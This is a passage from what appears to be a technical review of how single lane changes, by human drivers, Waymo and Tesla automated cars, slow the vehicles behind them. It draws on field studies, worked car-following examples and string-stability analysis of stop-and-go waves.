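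The lane changes may have partly caused the small speed differences. The approaching car was using adaptive cruise control, which began to slow it when the test car moved sideways, before the test car reached the line. Cellina and colleagues did not report how strong this slowing was. Their results also come from one car model with an automated follower, and a human driver might have slowed sooner, later or not at all.

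### What human drivers accept

Human drivers also leave short gaps. Mattas, Albano and colleagues found that drivers left less than the UN distance in 43% of the lane changes recorded on German motorways.

*Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024), a project of the German insurers' accident research arm (UDV) with Dresden University of Technology, used drones to film traffic at 20 places on open motorway and at five junctions. On three-lane sections, 30% of the drivers who moved from the right-hand to the middle lane used a gap of less than 100 m. In these cases, the vehicle behind was faster at least 80% of the time and more than 20 km/h faster about a quarter of the time.

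UDV calls such situations critical because the faster driver has to brake to prevent a collision. UDV infers this from speed and distance, as the published results contain no braking measurements. A gap under 100 m can also be long enough by UN standards. For a car at 100 km/h with a follower at 120 km/h, the critical distance is 35 or 41 m, depending on the reaction time.

In the drone recordings, 28% of all time gaps in the left-hand lane of two-lane motorways were under one second, and roughly another third were between one and two seconds. A car that finishes its lane change exactly one second ahead of its new follower therefore leaves more room than many drivers in that lane choose for themselves. This helps to explain why a one-second rule can seem strict to a driver waiting to move over, and why the drivers behind may tolerate a smaller gap.

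Drivers who moved to the left were closer to the vehicle in front than to the one behind, both before and after the lane change. Before moving out, 60% of them were within 50 m of the vehicle ahead and 28% within 25 m. Among lorries following other lorries, 40% were within 25 m. So many drivers wait for an opening close behind the slower vehicle, with little room to accelerate before they pull out. An automated car that keeps a longer distance from the vehicle ahead could use that space to accelerate before changing lanes, so that the vehicle behind it in the new lane has to brake less.

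Lane changes from slip roads were tighter, with up to 53% of drivers using a gap of less than 100 m to enter the motorway, but the speed differences were smaller. The following vehicle was faster in at least 60% of cases, and by 20 km/h or more in 15%.

UDV found no direct influence of lane changes on accidents, but it did not rule out an indirect one, in which a lane change makes several vehicles brake and leads to a rear-end collision further back. Police accident reports are not enough to reconstruct such a chain, so a lane change can contribute to a crash without appearing in the statistics.

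### Driverless cars and the drivers around them

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, has published recordings of its cars and the traffic around them. In *Analysis of discretionary lane-changing behaviors of autonomous vehicles based on real-world data*, Wen, Huang and colleagues used these recordings to compare 180 discretionary lane changes by Waymo cars with 178 by human drivers. They studied only lane changes on ordinary streets, made at about 45 km/h on average, because the recordings contained only 40 discretionary lane changes by Waymo cars on highways.

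The average rear gap was 1.6 s for both the Waymo cars and the human drivers. The Waymo cars kept more distance to the vehicle ahead, 1.7 s compared with 1.5 s. Their lane changes took 6.4 s on average and the human drivers' took 6.6 s, a difference that could be due to chance. The human drivers' lane changes varied more in duration.

During lane changes, the followers' speed varied less behind a Waymo car than behind a human driver, with an average standard deviation of 0.85 m/s compared with 1.05 m/s. How much their acceleration varied did not differ significantly. Still, the follower's speed changed by more than 20% in 43% of the Waymo lane changes.

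Wen and colleagues also estimate that the risk of a crash was half as high when a Waymo car changed lane as when a human driver did. The evidence for this is much weaker, because no crash occurred in the sample and they extrapolated from the shortest gaps in time between the two vehicles. They put the risk per lane change at 1.0% for Waymo (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.9%) and 2.0% for human drivers (0.3 to 7.8%). Almost all of the Waymo interval lies within the human one. A crash in every 50 human lane changes is also far more than occurs on real roads, so the model cannot be right about the absolute risk.

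In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) analysed 7,636 lane changes from the Waymo recordings, again at urban speeds. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the lane changers into two groups by features such as duration, sideways speed and acceleration, and to sort the vehicles behind them in the new lane by braking and speed changes. The group of lane changers with slower, gentler movements, which the researchers labelled cooperative, contained 69% of the Waymo cars and 58% of the human drivers.

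The "cooperative" label means something different for new followers. Those labelled cooperative slowed down, with an average peak braking of 3.0 m/s² and a speed loss of 18 km/h, while the others mostly gained speed. The cooperative group can therefore include both followers who make room out of politeness and followers who have to brake because of a reckless lane change. On city streets, some will also have been braking for a red light.

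In Chung and colleagues' counts, 32% of human followers were in the braking group when a Waymo car moved in ahead of them, compared with 25% when a human driver did. Drivers may yield more readily to a car they recognise as automated, or the Waymo cars may have changed lanes in places where followers had to slow anyway. The data cannot separate these explanations. Chung and colleagues also warn of inaccuracies in the recordings and present their work mainly as a method.

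In the same data, 61% of human drivers who moved in ahead of a Waymo car did so gently, compared with 57% of those who moved in ahead of another human driver. But in a field test with 18 participants by Soni and colleagues, which Chung and colleagues cite, drivers accepted smaller gaps when dealing with automated vehicles. If that became common on motorways, automated cars would more often have to restore a short gap after someone moved in ahead of them, however careful their own lane changes were.

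There is less motorway data on driverless cars. Waymo's comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers covers surface streets rather than freeways, according to the trade site EVwire. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. When the Waymo car had made a mistake, it had nearly always been too cautious. In October 2025, for example, one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. A limit that makes a car hesitate can therefore be dangerous in fast traffic.

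The dataset that Wen and colleagues used dates from 2021, and Waymo has since made its cars less cautious, so their results may not describe how the cars drive now. Waymo product manager Chris Ludwick called the change "really necessary for us to actually scale this up" in San Francisco, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. The article also mentions Waymo cars that changed lanes simultaneously in a tunnel.

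### Driving modes sold as more or less assertive

In 2022, Tesla's driver-assistance software let owners choose between three profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive. Axios reported in *Your Tesla could drive like a jerk* (2022) that the Assertive profile followed other cars more closely and changed lanes more often. Tesla still calls the system Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States. In Europe, it now sells the system as Tesla Assisted Driving after German objections to the old name (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026).

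There are now five profiles. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, describes them as follows:

- Sloth, the default, drives at or below the speed limit.
- Chill keeps to slower lanes and makes "minimal lane changes".
- Standard drives at a normal speed and adapts to the flow of traffic.
- Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often.
- Mad Max is faster than Hurry, again with frequent lane changes.

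These descriptions contain no rear gap, time gap or braking limit. A system can change lanes more often because it accepts a smaller advantage (a lower incentive threshold in the MOBIL model) or because it accepts a shorter gap (a looser safety condition). Accepting a smaller advantage adds lane changes without making each one harder on the following vehicle. If one lane change in ten makes somebody brake, a car that changes lanes 20 times on a journey causes two such events, and one that does so 40 times causes four. Accepting a shorter gap also makes each lane change more likely to cause braking.

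A car that pulls out at 125 km/h instead of 100 km/h makes a follower at 130 km/h brake less, because their speeds are closer. But the faster car also catches up with slower vehicles more often, so there are more reasons for it to change lanes.

The US road safety agency NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Mad Max profile within days of its release in October 2025, according to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. The Nashville method could be used to compare the profiles. The same car could change lanes on the same road in each profile, with an instrumented car behind it, and the recordings would show whether a more assertive profile shortens the rear gap or only increases the number of lane changes.

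## How one lane change slows the vehicles behind it

When a car changes lane, the driver behind it in the new lane has to make room, and drivers further back may then have to do the same. If the car is slower than the traffic it joins, it also holds up everyone behind until it speeds up. The average loss is small. In *On the quantification of the spatiotemporal impact of a single discretionary lane change*, Hou, Zou and colleagues (2024) estimate that the vehicles behind in the new lane lose about 11 m in total. But the loss varies widely between lane changes, and it should be much larger when vehicles follow each other closely.

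### The follower reacts before the car crosses the line

*The effects of lane-changing on the immediate follower* (2013) divides the new follower's response into two stages, which researchers call anticipation (before the car enters the lane) and relaxation (afterward).

To detect anticipation, they need to know how the driver would otherwise have followed the vehicle ahead. Many use a simple rule that Newell published in 2002:

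follower's position at time t + τ = leader's position at time t − d

The follower repeats the leader's movements τ seconds later and d metres further back. A driver making room for another vehicle lags by more than τ.

*How gaps are created during anticipation of lane changes* (Chen, Knoop and colleagues, 2023) applied this rule to 4,698 cases filmed by drone at three busy merges in Nanjing, where traffic averaged 18 to 42 km/h and the normal lag was 1.3 s. In one case, the follower made room without braking, by staying at about 32 km/h while the vehicle ahead accelerated from 32 to 42 km/h. The follower's lag grew from 1.6 to 2.3 s before the merging car crossed the line. In 231 cases, the driver behind closed the gap instead and overtook the car that was trying to change lanes.

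A limit on how hard a lane change may make the follower brake does not account for followers who make room by not accelerating, although they lose time too. Others brake before the car enters their lane, as about 44% of the 5,339 new followers did in a study by Yang, Wang and Quddus (2019). The study's data also suggested that the risk of a rear-end collision was higher at this stage than afterwards.

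In a second paper, *Modeling the impact of lane-changing's anticipation on car-following behavior* (2023), the same team warns that early braking can start a new slowdown or strengthen one already passing through. The Nanjing drivers were in slow traffic at merges, where many of the lane changes were unavoidable. Drivers at 100 km/h may respond differently to a car that is changing lanes only to overtake.

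### The follower restores the gap afterwards

After a car changes lane, its new follower is often closer than usual and gradually drops back. The car that changed lane may do the same behind its new leader. *Passing rates to measure relaxation and impact of lane-changing in congestion* (Duret, Ahn and Buisson, 2010) measured this adjustment, called relaxation, on two congested Californian freeways, using recordings of more than 5,000 vehicles on each. Relaxation took about 15 s, and longer in the shoulder lane. *Incorporating Driver Relaxation into Factory Adaptive Cruise Control to Reduce Lane-Change Disruptions* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues) gives a duration of 20 to 30 s.

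Duret and colleagues also examined groups of ten or more vehicles in which several lane changes had taken place. Traffic in these groups returned to its earlier state once the drivers had restored their gaps.

### Idealised example 1: a legal gap that still causes braking

Suppose a car moves in 27.8 m ahead of its new follower, and both are travelling at 100 km/h. The time gap is exactly one second, so the lane change satisfies the UN rule. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car-following model introduced earlier, gives the follower's response as

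acceleration = a × (1 − (v / v_0)⁴ − (s* / s)²)

where v_0 is the speed the driver would like to travel at. Let that be 120 km/h, with a preferred time gap of 1.5 s, a standstill gap of 2 m and a maximum acceleration a of 1 m/s².

- The desired gap s* is 2 + 1.5 × 27.8, or 43.7 m. The actual gap s is 27.8 m, so the last term is 2.47.
- The speed term is (100 / 120)⁴, or 0.48.
- The acceleration is 1 − 0.48 − 2.47, or about −2 m/s².

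The follower therefore brakes at 2 m/s² after a lane change that meets both the one-second rule and the 3 m/s² cap. With these settings, the modelled driver holds a steady 100 km/h only at a gap of 61 m, so the follower has to drop back 33 m even though it started at the same speed as the vehicle ahead. If its comfortable braking rate is 2 m/s², it slows by about 6 km/h in the first three seconds and then takes much longer to open the rest of the gap.

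Real drivers brake more gently than this. *A formulation of the relaxation phenomenon for lane changing dynamics* (Keane and Gao, 2019) fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to recorded vehicles on a Californian freeway. The model produced realistic accelerations for only 57% of the 1,101 vehicles that changed lane or had a vehicle ahead do so, compared with 94% of vehicles not involved in a lane change.

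Their remedy is to let the simulated driver respond to a gap that shrinks gradually:

gap used by the model = actual gap + (old gap − new gap) × (1 − t / c)

Here, t is the time since the lane change and c is the relaxation time, after which the extra distance is gone. This raised the share with realistic accelerations to 77%. The best-fitting relaxation time varied greatly between drivers, with a median of 8.7 s and a mean of 21.1 s.

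With relaxation at the median value, the hardest braking in the example falls from 2 m/s² to about 0.2 m/s², which a driver can achieve by easing off the accelerator. The follower still has to drop back 33 m and still slows by 5 or 6 km/h, which is most of the original slowdown, but the slowing is spread over about ten seconds.

The original calculation may describe a car on adaptive cruise control more accurately than a human driver. According to Zhou and colleagues, current systems aim for a fixed time gap and often change speed abruptly when another car moves in close ahead. The same lane change could therefore cause sharper braking as more of the following vehicles use adaptive cruise control, unless manufacturers build relaxation into these systems.

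### The space left in the old lane

The car also leaves a gap in its old lane. If the vehicles behind close it, they gain some of the distance that vehicles in the new lane lose, but they may have no reason to. For example, when a car pulls out from behind a lorry, the vehicle behind it can close the gap but then has to drive at the lorry's speed.

Coifman and colleagues (2006), cited by Duret and colleagues, found that a vehicle entering a lane causes more delay than a vehicle leaving it saves. Their method did not account for the temporary short gaps during relaxation.

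Closing the gap can also add risk, because the old follower has to drive faster than the vehicle ahead. A driver from another lane may move into the gap before it closes.

### A slow car in a fast lane

A lane change at matched speeds causes a slowdown because the follower wants a longer gap. When the car is slower than its new lane, a second mechanism adds to the slowdown. Laval and Daganzo (2006), in *Lane-changing in traffic streams*, proposed that such a car opens a stretch of empty road, called a void, which reduces flow.

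The car enters at the speed of its old lane and needs time to accelerate. Nobody behind it in the new lane can pass without changing lane, so it acts as a moving bottleneck. Meanwhile, the new leader pulls away. By the time the car has reached the lane's speed, the gap ahead has grown by

void = (speed difference)² / (2 × acceleration)

A car that enters a 130 km/h lane at 100 km/h and accelerates at 1 m/s² opens a void of 35 m ahead of it, which traffic at 130 km/h covers in one second. If the car has first slowed to 85 km/h behind a lorry, the void is 78 m, or 2.2 s, which is more than the headway of one vehicle at capacity.

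A strict gap rule can therefore make the eventual lane change more disruptive, because a car that loses speed while waiting leaves more empty road ahead of it. The empty stretch would be shorter if the car gained speed before moving over or accelerated harder. Accelerating at 2 m/s² would halve its length in both cases.

*Multi-Lane Hybrid Traffic Flow Model* (Laval and Daganzo, 2004) presents the full model. It treats each lane as a separate stream and each lane changer as a single vehicle with limited acceleration. In the model, drivers want to change lanes more often as the speed difference between lanes grows.

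One test simulated traffic passing a slow-moving obstruction on a multi-lane road. Lane changes close to the obstruction left the largest voids, because the lanes differed most in speed there. Flow past the obstruction was lowest when the obstruction moved at about 30 mph (48 km/h). Flow was higher past faster obstructions because the lanes differed less in speed, and past very slow ones because many drivers changed lane far upstream, where both lanes were still moving at similar speeds. The results matched road experiments reasonably well, but the experiments did not cover obstructions slower than 30 mph.

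That agreement supports the theory only indirectly, because it concerns total flow and other mechanisms could produce the same totals. The model also leaves out relaxation, which would let the vehicle behind the lane-changing car stay close for a while and lose less distance at first.

### Idealised example 2: how many followers absorb one car

A lane can take in another car with little delay if its drivers have enough spare room. Suppose each vehicle needs a headway of at least 1.4 s, measured front to front. When a car joins the lane, the vehicles behind it must together make room for another 1.4 s.

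If vehicles pass every 2.0 s, each has 0.6 s of slack. The new follower uses all its slack and is still delayed by 0.8 s. The second follower uses another 0.6 s and is delayed by 0.2 s. The third has enough slack to absorb the remaining delay, so the vehicles behind it don't have to slow down. If vehicles pass every 1.5 s, each has only 0.1 s of slack, and it takes fourteen of them to absorb the delay from the same lane change.

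| Slack per vehicle | Flow in the lane | Delay to the new follower | Follower that absorbs the last of it | Delay to all followers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 1,800 per hour | 0.8 s | Third | 1.0 s |
| 0.3 s | 2,100 per hour | 1.1 s | Fifth | 2.6 s |
| 0.1 s | 2,400 per hour | 1.3 s | Fourteenth | 9.1 s |

A third more traffic makes the total delay nine times as large but raises the new follower's own delay only from 0.8 to 1.3 s. A rule based only on the new follower's delay would therefore leave out most of the extra delay that a lane change causes in a nearly full lane compared with a busy one.

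The delay also reaches far beyond the range of a car's rear sensors, since fourteen followers occupy almost 600 m at 100 km/h and one vehicle every 1.5 s. If the car enters slowly and leaves a void of 2.2 s, the followers have to absorb 3.6 s in total, which takes 36 vehicles with 0.1 s of slack each.

The calculation assumes that every driver gives up all the available slack and slows no more than necessary. Drivers who keep some slack pass more of the delay to the vehicles behind. Braking too hard can make the disturbance grow along the line, as the next section explains.

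### What 228 lane changes cost in Japan

Hou and colleagues measured the effect of single lane changes in real traffic. The recordings they used give every vehicle's position ten times a second on three stretches of Japanese expressway, each 1.6 to 2.7 km long. Earlier datasets covered only 420 to 640 m of road, too little to follow a disturbance far upstream.

They selected 228 discretionary lane changes. To isolate each one, they required that no vehicle upstream move into either lane within 50 s before or after. They then proceeded in four steps:

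1. They used Newell's rule to estimate when the disturbance should reach each follower.
2. For every half second, they compared the distance each follower travelled with that of the vehicle ahead of the gap. A follower at 95 km/h behind a leader at 100 km/h loses 0.7 m in that time.
3. They counted a follower as affected only if the difference went beyond that driver's earlier fluctuations and lasted longer than any earlier one.
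4. They continued upstream until two followers in a row were unaffected, and added up the excess distances.

The comparison with the vehicle ahead excludes some slowdowns that would have happened without the lane change, because slower traffic further ahead also slows that vehicle.

| | New lane | Old lane | Both lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average duration of the effect | 23.8 s | 25.0 s | |
| Average number of vehicles affected | 5.6 | 5.3 | |
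| Average distance gained or lost | −10.8 m | +4.7 m | −6.1 m |
| 95% confidence interval | −21.4 to −0.2 m | −6.4 to 15.9 m | −20.9 to 9.8 m |
| Median | 0.0 m | 0.0 m | +0.7 m |
| Middle half of lane changes | −27.1 to 12.9 m | −12.4 to 21.2 m | −50.8 to 35.5 m |

On average, the following vehicles in the new lane lose distance, and those in the old lane gain less than half as much. Only the loss in the new lane is distinguishable from zero, and only barely. That loss is also small, since 10.8 m is about half a second of travel at 80 km/h, shared between several vehicles.

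Individual lane changes differed widely from the averages. The median net effect across both lanes was +0.7 m, so about half of the lane changes caused no net loss. In a quarter of them, the followers lost more than 50 m in total, and in another quarter they gained more than 35 m. A limit that prevented lane changes indiscriminately would therefore stop many helpful ones.

In the new lane, the first follower lost only 2.1 m on average, about a fifth of the total. Vehicles further back lost the rest, and neither the UN critical distance nor the MOBIL model includes them. The first follower's loss is far below the 33 m in the first worked example. Drivers probably choose larger openings than in that example, and the method counts only the part of each deviation that exceeds normal fluctuations.

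Hou and colleagues also calculated how long each follower spent at a time to collision of 4.5 s or less, compared with an equally long period beforehand. This time at risk increased on average, but not after most lane changes. It increased after 35% of them when both lanes were counted, 25% in the new lane alone and 18% in the old lane.

The estimated number of affected vehicles is probably too high. In 150 similar traffic situations without a lane change, the same method still classed 32% of the followers as affected, compared with 80% after the matching real lane changes. An older method did much worse, classing 88% of followers as affected when no vehicle had changed lane.

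The first version of the paper, *On the precise quantification of the impact of a single discretionary lane change* (2024), gave the same averages without the confidence intervals or this comparison. The revised version, published in *Accident Analysis & Prevention* in 2026, makes more cautious claims about cause and effect.

The Japanese study also left out some of the traffic that matters most for operational limits, because it included only isolated lane changes. In dense traffic, lane changes often follow one another closely, and one may prompt the next. In *Exploring the stimulative effect on following drivers in a consecutive lane-change*, Gu, Li and Cen (2022) found 472 cases on German motorways in which a second driver followed another into the same lane within nine seconds. The second driver tended to fare worse. The Japanese study covered no more than 500 m upstream, which is less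 than the fourteen followers in the second worked example would occupy.

### Choosing the path with the followers in mind

*Hierarchical automatic lane-changing motion planning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested in simulation whether an automated car can change lanes with less disruption to the vehicles behind it. The car entered a lane ahead of several human-driven vehicles, all of which slowed down. Its planner chose how long the lane change should take and how far along the road it should end. The planner's measure of loss included sudden changes in acceleration and shortfalls from desired speed, for both the car and its followers. Compared with a planner that considered only the car, it reduced the total loss to nearby vehicles and raised speed and throughput around the lane change.

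The second study, *Pareto-optimal lane-changing motion planning in mixed traffic* (Li, Li and Ni, 2021), also let the car choose when to start. This reduced the study's cost function, which combined comfort, efficiency and safety, by 11 to 49%, depending on the conditions. A 49% reduction therefore does not mean that the followers lost half as much time.

These simulations suggest that two lane changes into the same opening can affect the traffic behind differently. They are weaker evidence about the size of the benefit, because a car-following model controlled the followers and its responses were available to the planner. A real car would have to predict the behavior of drivers, who may make room early, close the gap or tolerate a short following distance for 20 seconds.

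### Which variables matter most

The Japanese results do not separate the effects of rear gap, speed difference, density and duration, so any ranking of these factors has to be based mainly on the mechanics.

How far the disturbance spreads probably depends most on traffic density, which determines the slack between vehicles. In the second worked example, reducing the slack from 0.6 to 0.1 s made the same lane change cause nine times as much total delay.

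How much the new follower has to slow down depends mostly on the speed difference. A follower at matched speed can restore a short gap by driving only 5 or 6 km/h slower, whereas one that is 30 km/h faster may have to slow by the full 30 km/h. The void also grows with the square of the speed difference, so halving the difference reduces the void by three quarters.

The rear gap mainly determines how abruptly the follower has to brake. In the first worked example, increasing it from 1 to 1.5 s reduces the initial braking from 2 to 0.6 m/s², and at 2 s the follower hardly brakes. But if the opening between two vehicles stays the same, a longer gap behind the lane-changing car means a shorter one ahead of it. The car still takes up 1.4 s of lane time, so a longer rear gap reduces the total delay only if the car waits for a larger opening.

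The duration of the lane change probably matters least within the range of current systems. At 100 km/h, a car that straddles the line for one second longer occupies both lanes for another 28 m, but its new follower also has more time to make room gently.

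## When a slowdown grows into a stop-and-go wave or a lasting loss of capacity

A slowdown behind a lane change dies out if each vehicle slows less than the one ahead, and grows if each slows more. The gain is the follower's drop in speed divided by that of the vehicle ahead. If the vehicle ahead slows by 1 m/s and its follower by 0.95 m/s, the gain is 0.95. After ten followers with that gain, the 1 m/s drop shrinks to 0.60 m/s. With a gain of 1.1, it grows to 2.6 m/s.

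The gain also depends on how quickly the speed changes. A driver may hardly respond to a brief touch of the brakes ahead and yet overreact to a slowdown that lasts half a minute. A line of vehicles is therefore string stable only if the gain G is at most one for disturbances of every frequency ω:

|G(ω)| ≤ 1

The gain of a whole line is the product of its followers' gains, so a disturbance can be smaller by the end of the line even if some followers amplify it, as long as others damp it enough. For example, five followers with a gain of 1.1 and five with a gain of 0.9 together reduce a 1 m/s dip in speed to 0.95 m/s.

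A constant gain per vehicle describes only the early growth of a disturbance. At a gain of 1.1, thirty followers would turn a 1 m/s dip in speed into one of 17 m/s (63 km/h), which is more than the speed of vehicles in a queue. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2024) reviews field experiments in which disturbances grew quickly at first and then levelled off.

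### Why the same disturbance fades at 100 km/h and grows at 30 km/h

For small disturbances, the Intelligent Driver Model and similar models reduce to three sensitivities. The follower's acceleration changes by

A × (change in gap) + B × (leader's speed change − own speed change) − C × (own speed change)

A is the reaction to a gap that has become too short or too long, B the reaction to a speed difference, and C the tendency to return to the earlier speed. The gain is then

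|G(ω)|² = (A² + B²ω²) / ((A − ω²)² + (B + C)²ω²)

and it stays at or below one at every frequency if

C² + 2BC ≥ 2A

A strong reaction to the gap makes traffic less stable. When the vehicle ahead slows, the speed difference appears at once, but the gap takes seconds to shrink. A driver who responds mainly to the gap therefore starts braking late and has to brake more than the driver ahead did.

The modelled driver from the previous section's first worked example, who prefers a 1.5 s time gap, meets this condition at 100 km/h but not at 30 km/h.

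| | Free-flowing traffic | Queue |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Gap to the vehicle ahead | 61 m | 14.5 m |
| Vehicles per kilometre | 15 | 53 |
| Flow in the lane | 1,530 per hour | 1,580 per hour |
| C² + 2BC | 0.060 | 0.212 |
| 2A | 0.034 | 0.274 |
| Gain for a speed swing that repeats every 38 s | 0.74 | 1.02 |
| What remains of a 1 m/s dip after 10 vehicles | 0.05 m/s | 1.24 m/s |
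| What remains after 50 vehicles | Practically nothing | 2.9 m/s |

In the queue, the gap is only a quarter as long, so losing one metre of it changes the driver's acceleration eight times as much. The other two sensitivities at most double. Even with a gain of 1.02 per vehicle, the dip in speed grows to a third of the vehicles' speed after 50 vehicles.

The flow is almost the same in both cases, so a limit on lane changes based only on vehicles per hour would apply equally to both, even though a slowdown fades in one and grows in the other. Speed or density would be a better basis for the limit.

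The modelled driver begins to amplify disturbances below about 80 km/h, but real traffic seems to stay stable at lower speeds. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) cites platoon experiments and freeway data that put the threshold at 8 to 11 m/s, or about 29 to 40 km/h. Density also mattered in an experiment by Tadaki and colleagues, according to *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025).

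The same simulated lane-change behaviour can spread a disturbance or remove one, depending on the state of the traffic. In one two-lane simulation in *Stability analysis of microscopic models for traffic flow with lane changing* (2022), one lane was unstable only when it held between 68 and 100 vehicles, and the other only when it held between 57 and 130, so extremely dense traffic can be stable again. With 90 vehicles in each lane and small irregularities in one of them, frequent lane changes and the instability together produced stop-and-go waves in both. In another run, a burst of lane changes at the start made the traffic more regular, and few more followed.

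### Waves that began at lane changes

Evidence from real motorways that lane changes start waves comes mainly from queues near slip roads. *Freeway Traffic Oscillations* (Mauch and Cassidy, 2002) examined several days of traffic on about 10 km of freeway with entrances and exits, using data from Ontario's transport ministry. Speed oscillations arose only in queues. They recurred every few minutes and travelled upstream at 22 to 24 km/h, whether flow in the queue was 850 or 2,000 vehicles an hour per lane.

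New oscillations formed near the interchanges, in moderately dense queues, and grew to full size as they moved upstream. Their formation correlated strongly with lane changes. The pattern was less evident in a very dense queue behind an incident, even though drivers also changed lanes often near the interchanges there. Mauch and Cassidy concluded that lane changes triggered the oscillations in moderately dense queues more than car-following did.

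That very dense queue matters for operational limits because it suggests that the number of lane changes alone does not determine how many waves form. Speeds in such a queue are low in every lane, so a car that changes lanes may differ little in speed from its new neighbours. This is a possible explanation, but the study does not establish it.

Ahn and Cassidy (2007) found in *Freeway traffic oscillations and vehicle lane-change maneuvers* that oscillations upstream of bottlenecks formed in single lanes when drivers squeezed in from neighbouring ones. Further lane changes sometimes enlarged the oscillations as they travelled through the queue.

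*Formation and Spatial Evolution of Traffic Oscillations*, a talk by Ahn (2006) on this research, describes how oscillations began at two congested freeway sites. A vehicle entered a relatively small space, the vehicles immediately behind it braked briefly, and an oscillation began. This is the closest that field research has come to linking a short gap with a wave. Ahn found no oscillation there that had formed or grown through car-following alone.

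Oscillations that had started elsewhere often shrank when they passed a merge completely covered by the queue. Ahn attributes this to vehicles entering from the queued slip road, whose inflow counteracted the oscillations' growth.

Wang and Coifman (2008) found that drivers take much longer to respond to a vehicle that leaves their lane than to one that enters it. When a car changes lanes, traffic in the new lane therefore slows before traffic in the old lane closes the gap. Wang and Coifman conclude that this imbalance travels upstream and appears to be a source of the oscillations in queues.

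### Waves without any lane change

Other researchers have produced waves on roads where nobody could change lane. In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues had 22 drivers follow each other around a single-lane ring in Japan, and stop-and-go waves formed without a bottleneck. Stern and colleagues reproduced the result in Arizona with 19 to 22 vehicles, then used one automated vehicle to dissipate the waves. *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations in car-following* (2018) cites both experiments as proof that oscillations need neither bottlenecks nor lane changes. It also describes a theory by Laval and Leclercq (2010) in which timid and aggressive drivers start the oscillations by departing from normal following.

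The ring experiments show that a slowdown can grow into a stop-and-go wave, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens on motorways. On a ring, a disturbance keeps returning to the same drivers, so even a weak one has unlimited time to grow. On a motorway, the disturbance moves upstream and reaches new drivers until it fades or meets open traffic.

Video of US-101 in California provides only limited evidence that car-following, rather than lane changing, causes waves. According to *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, the waves there seem to form mostly among vehicles in the same lane, although sudden lane changes may trigger them. But the video covers only 640 m of road. At 20 km/h, a wave crosses that distance in less than two minutes, so many of the waves probably started further downstream, out of view.

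You can't tell what triggered a wave from its form. *A comparison study* cites 2011 research that found oscillations had similar speed, duration and size regardless of their trigger.

The two views are compatible. A lane change can supply the initial disturbance, and the drivers behind determine whether it grows. Even an abrupt lane change causes only a temporary disturbance in a stable line of traffic, but a slight variation in one driver's speed is enough to start a wave in an unstable line. Preventing a particular lane change might therefore only delay the next wave. The value of a strict limit depends heavily on the length of that delay, which is unknown.

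### What the cameras near Nashville have added

"It was completely unknown how common phantom traffic jams are", Daniel Work of Vanderbilt University told Route Fifty in *Why am I stuck in traffic?* (2023). Work helps to lead I-24 MOTION, a camera network that recorded about 20 waves in three hours every morning. The cameras are on the road where Mattas and colleagues tested assisted lane changes.

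Ji and colleagues developed a program to find the waves. It marks each point where a vehicle's speed drops below a chosen threshold (the front of a wave) or rises above it again (the tail), and then links neighbouring points. In data from one lane on 22 November 2022, it found 61 waves containing 170 fronts with a threshold of 15 mph (24 km/h), and 398 fronts with a threshold of 40 mph. Any claim about how many waves a lane-change rule would prevent therefore depends on the threshold.

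The recordings largely agree with the earlier wave speeds. *I-24 MOTION* (2023), which describes the camera system, reports waves moving upstream at 12 to 13 mph (19 to 21 km/h). Ji and colleagues measured averages of roughly 10 to 14 mph for fronts that travelled at least half a mile.

They also found that waves usually lengthen as they travel. At the 15 mph threshold in the innermost lane, fronts moved at 11.7 mph and tails at 11.2 mph. At these speeds, a wave grows about 300 m longer as it crosses the 6.75 km section. The textbook description, in which a wave keeps its length, is therefore an approximation.

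Waves also merged and split, some several times over a few miles. If two slowdowns merge, tracing the resulting wave back downstream is not enough to attribute it to a single lane change.

The outer lanes had more fronts than the inner lanes, but the outer lanes' fronts covered shorter distances and moved less steadily. Ji and colleagues suggest that the slip roads may be responsible. More lane changes near the slip roads would fit this pattern, but so would traffic entering and leaving the road. They say that researchers still have too little data to draw statistical conclusions about how waves start.

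The size of the newer datasets can mislead, because some contain trajectories of virtual vehicles, which can show how a wave travels but not how much room a real car had when it changed lane. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) analyses more than 500,000 such trajectories from morning traffic between May and July 2024. The researchers started a virtual vehicle every four seconds and used measured traffic speeds to calculate how it would have moved. Ji and colleagues also used virtual vehicles, because camera tracking loses real ones in dense traffic and may confuse one with another.

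### Does congestion cause lane changes?

A correlation between lane changes and congestion could arise in three ways. Lane changes may slow traffic. Slow traffic may also prompt lane changes, because drivers leave a lane when the next one moves faster. Or something else, such as a surge of vehicles from a slip road, may cause both.

Gao and Levinson (2023), in *Lane changing and congestion are mutually reinforcing?*, used vehicle trajectories from the M1 motorway in Sydney to examine the direction of influence between lane changes and congestion. They used a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one quantity improve the forecast of another beyond what the second quantity's own past allows. Lane changes and congestion each helped to predict the other, and the relationship was stronger at peak times on ordinary stretches of the motorway.

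The Granger causality test measures whether lane changes help predict a slowdown, not whether they cause it. Suppose 200 vehicles enter from a slip road within a few minutes. Drivers change lanes immediately to make room, and two minutes later the motorway slows because it is too full. The lane changes predict the slowdown, even if it would have happened without them.

Mauch and Cassidy's correlation has the same problem, because interchanges have many lane changes but also extra vehicles and drivers looking for their exit. Ahn and Cassidy's evidence is stronger because they observed oscillations forming as drivers squeezed in. But a driver may move over because the old lane has begun to slow, and that slowdown could spread even without the lane change.

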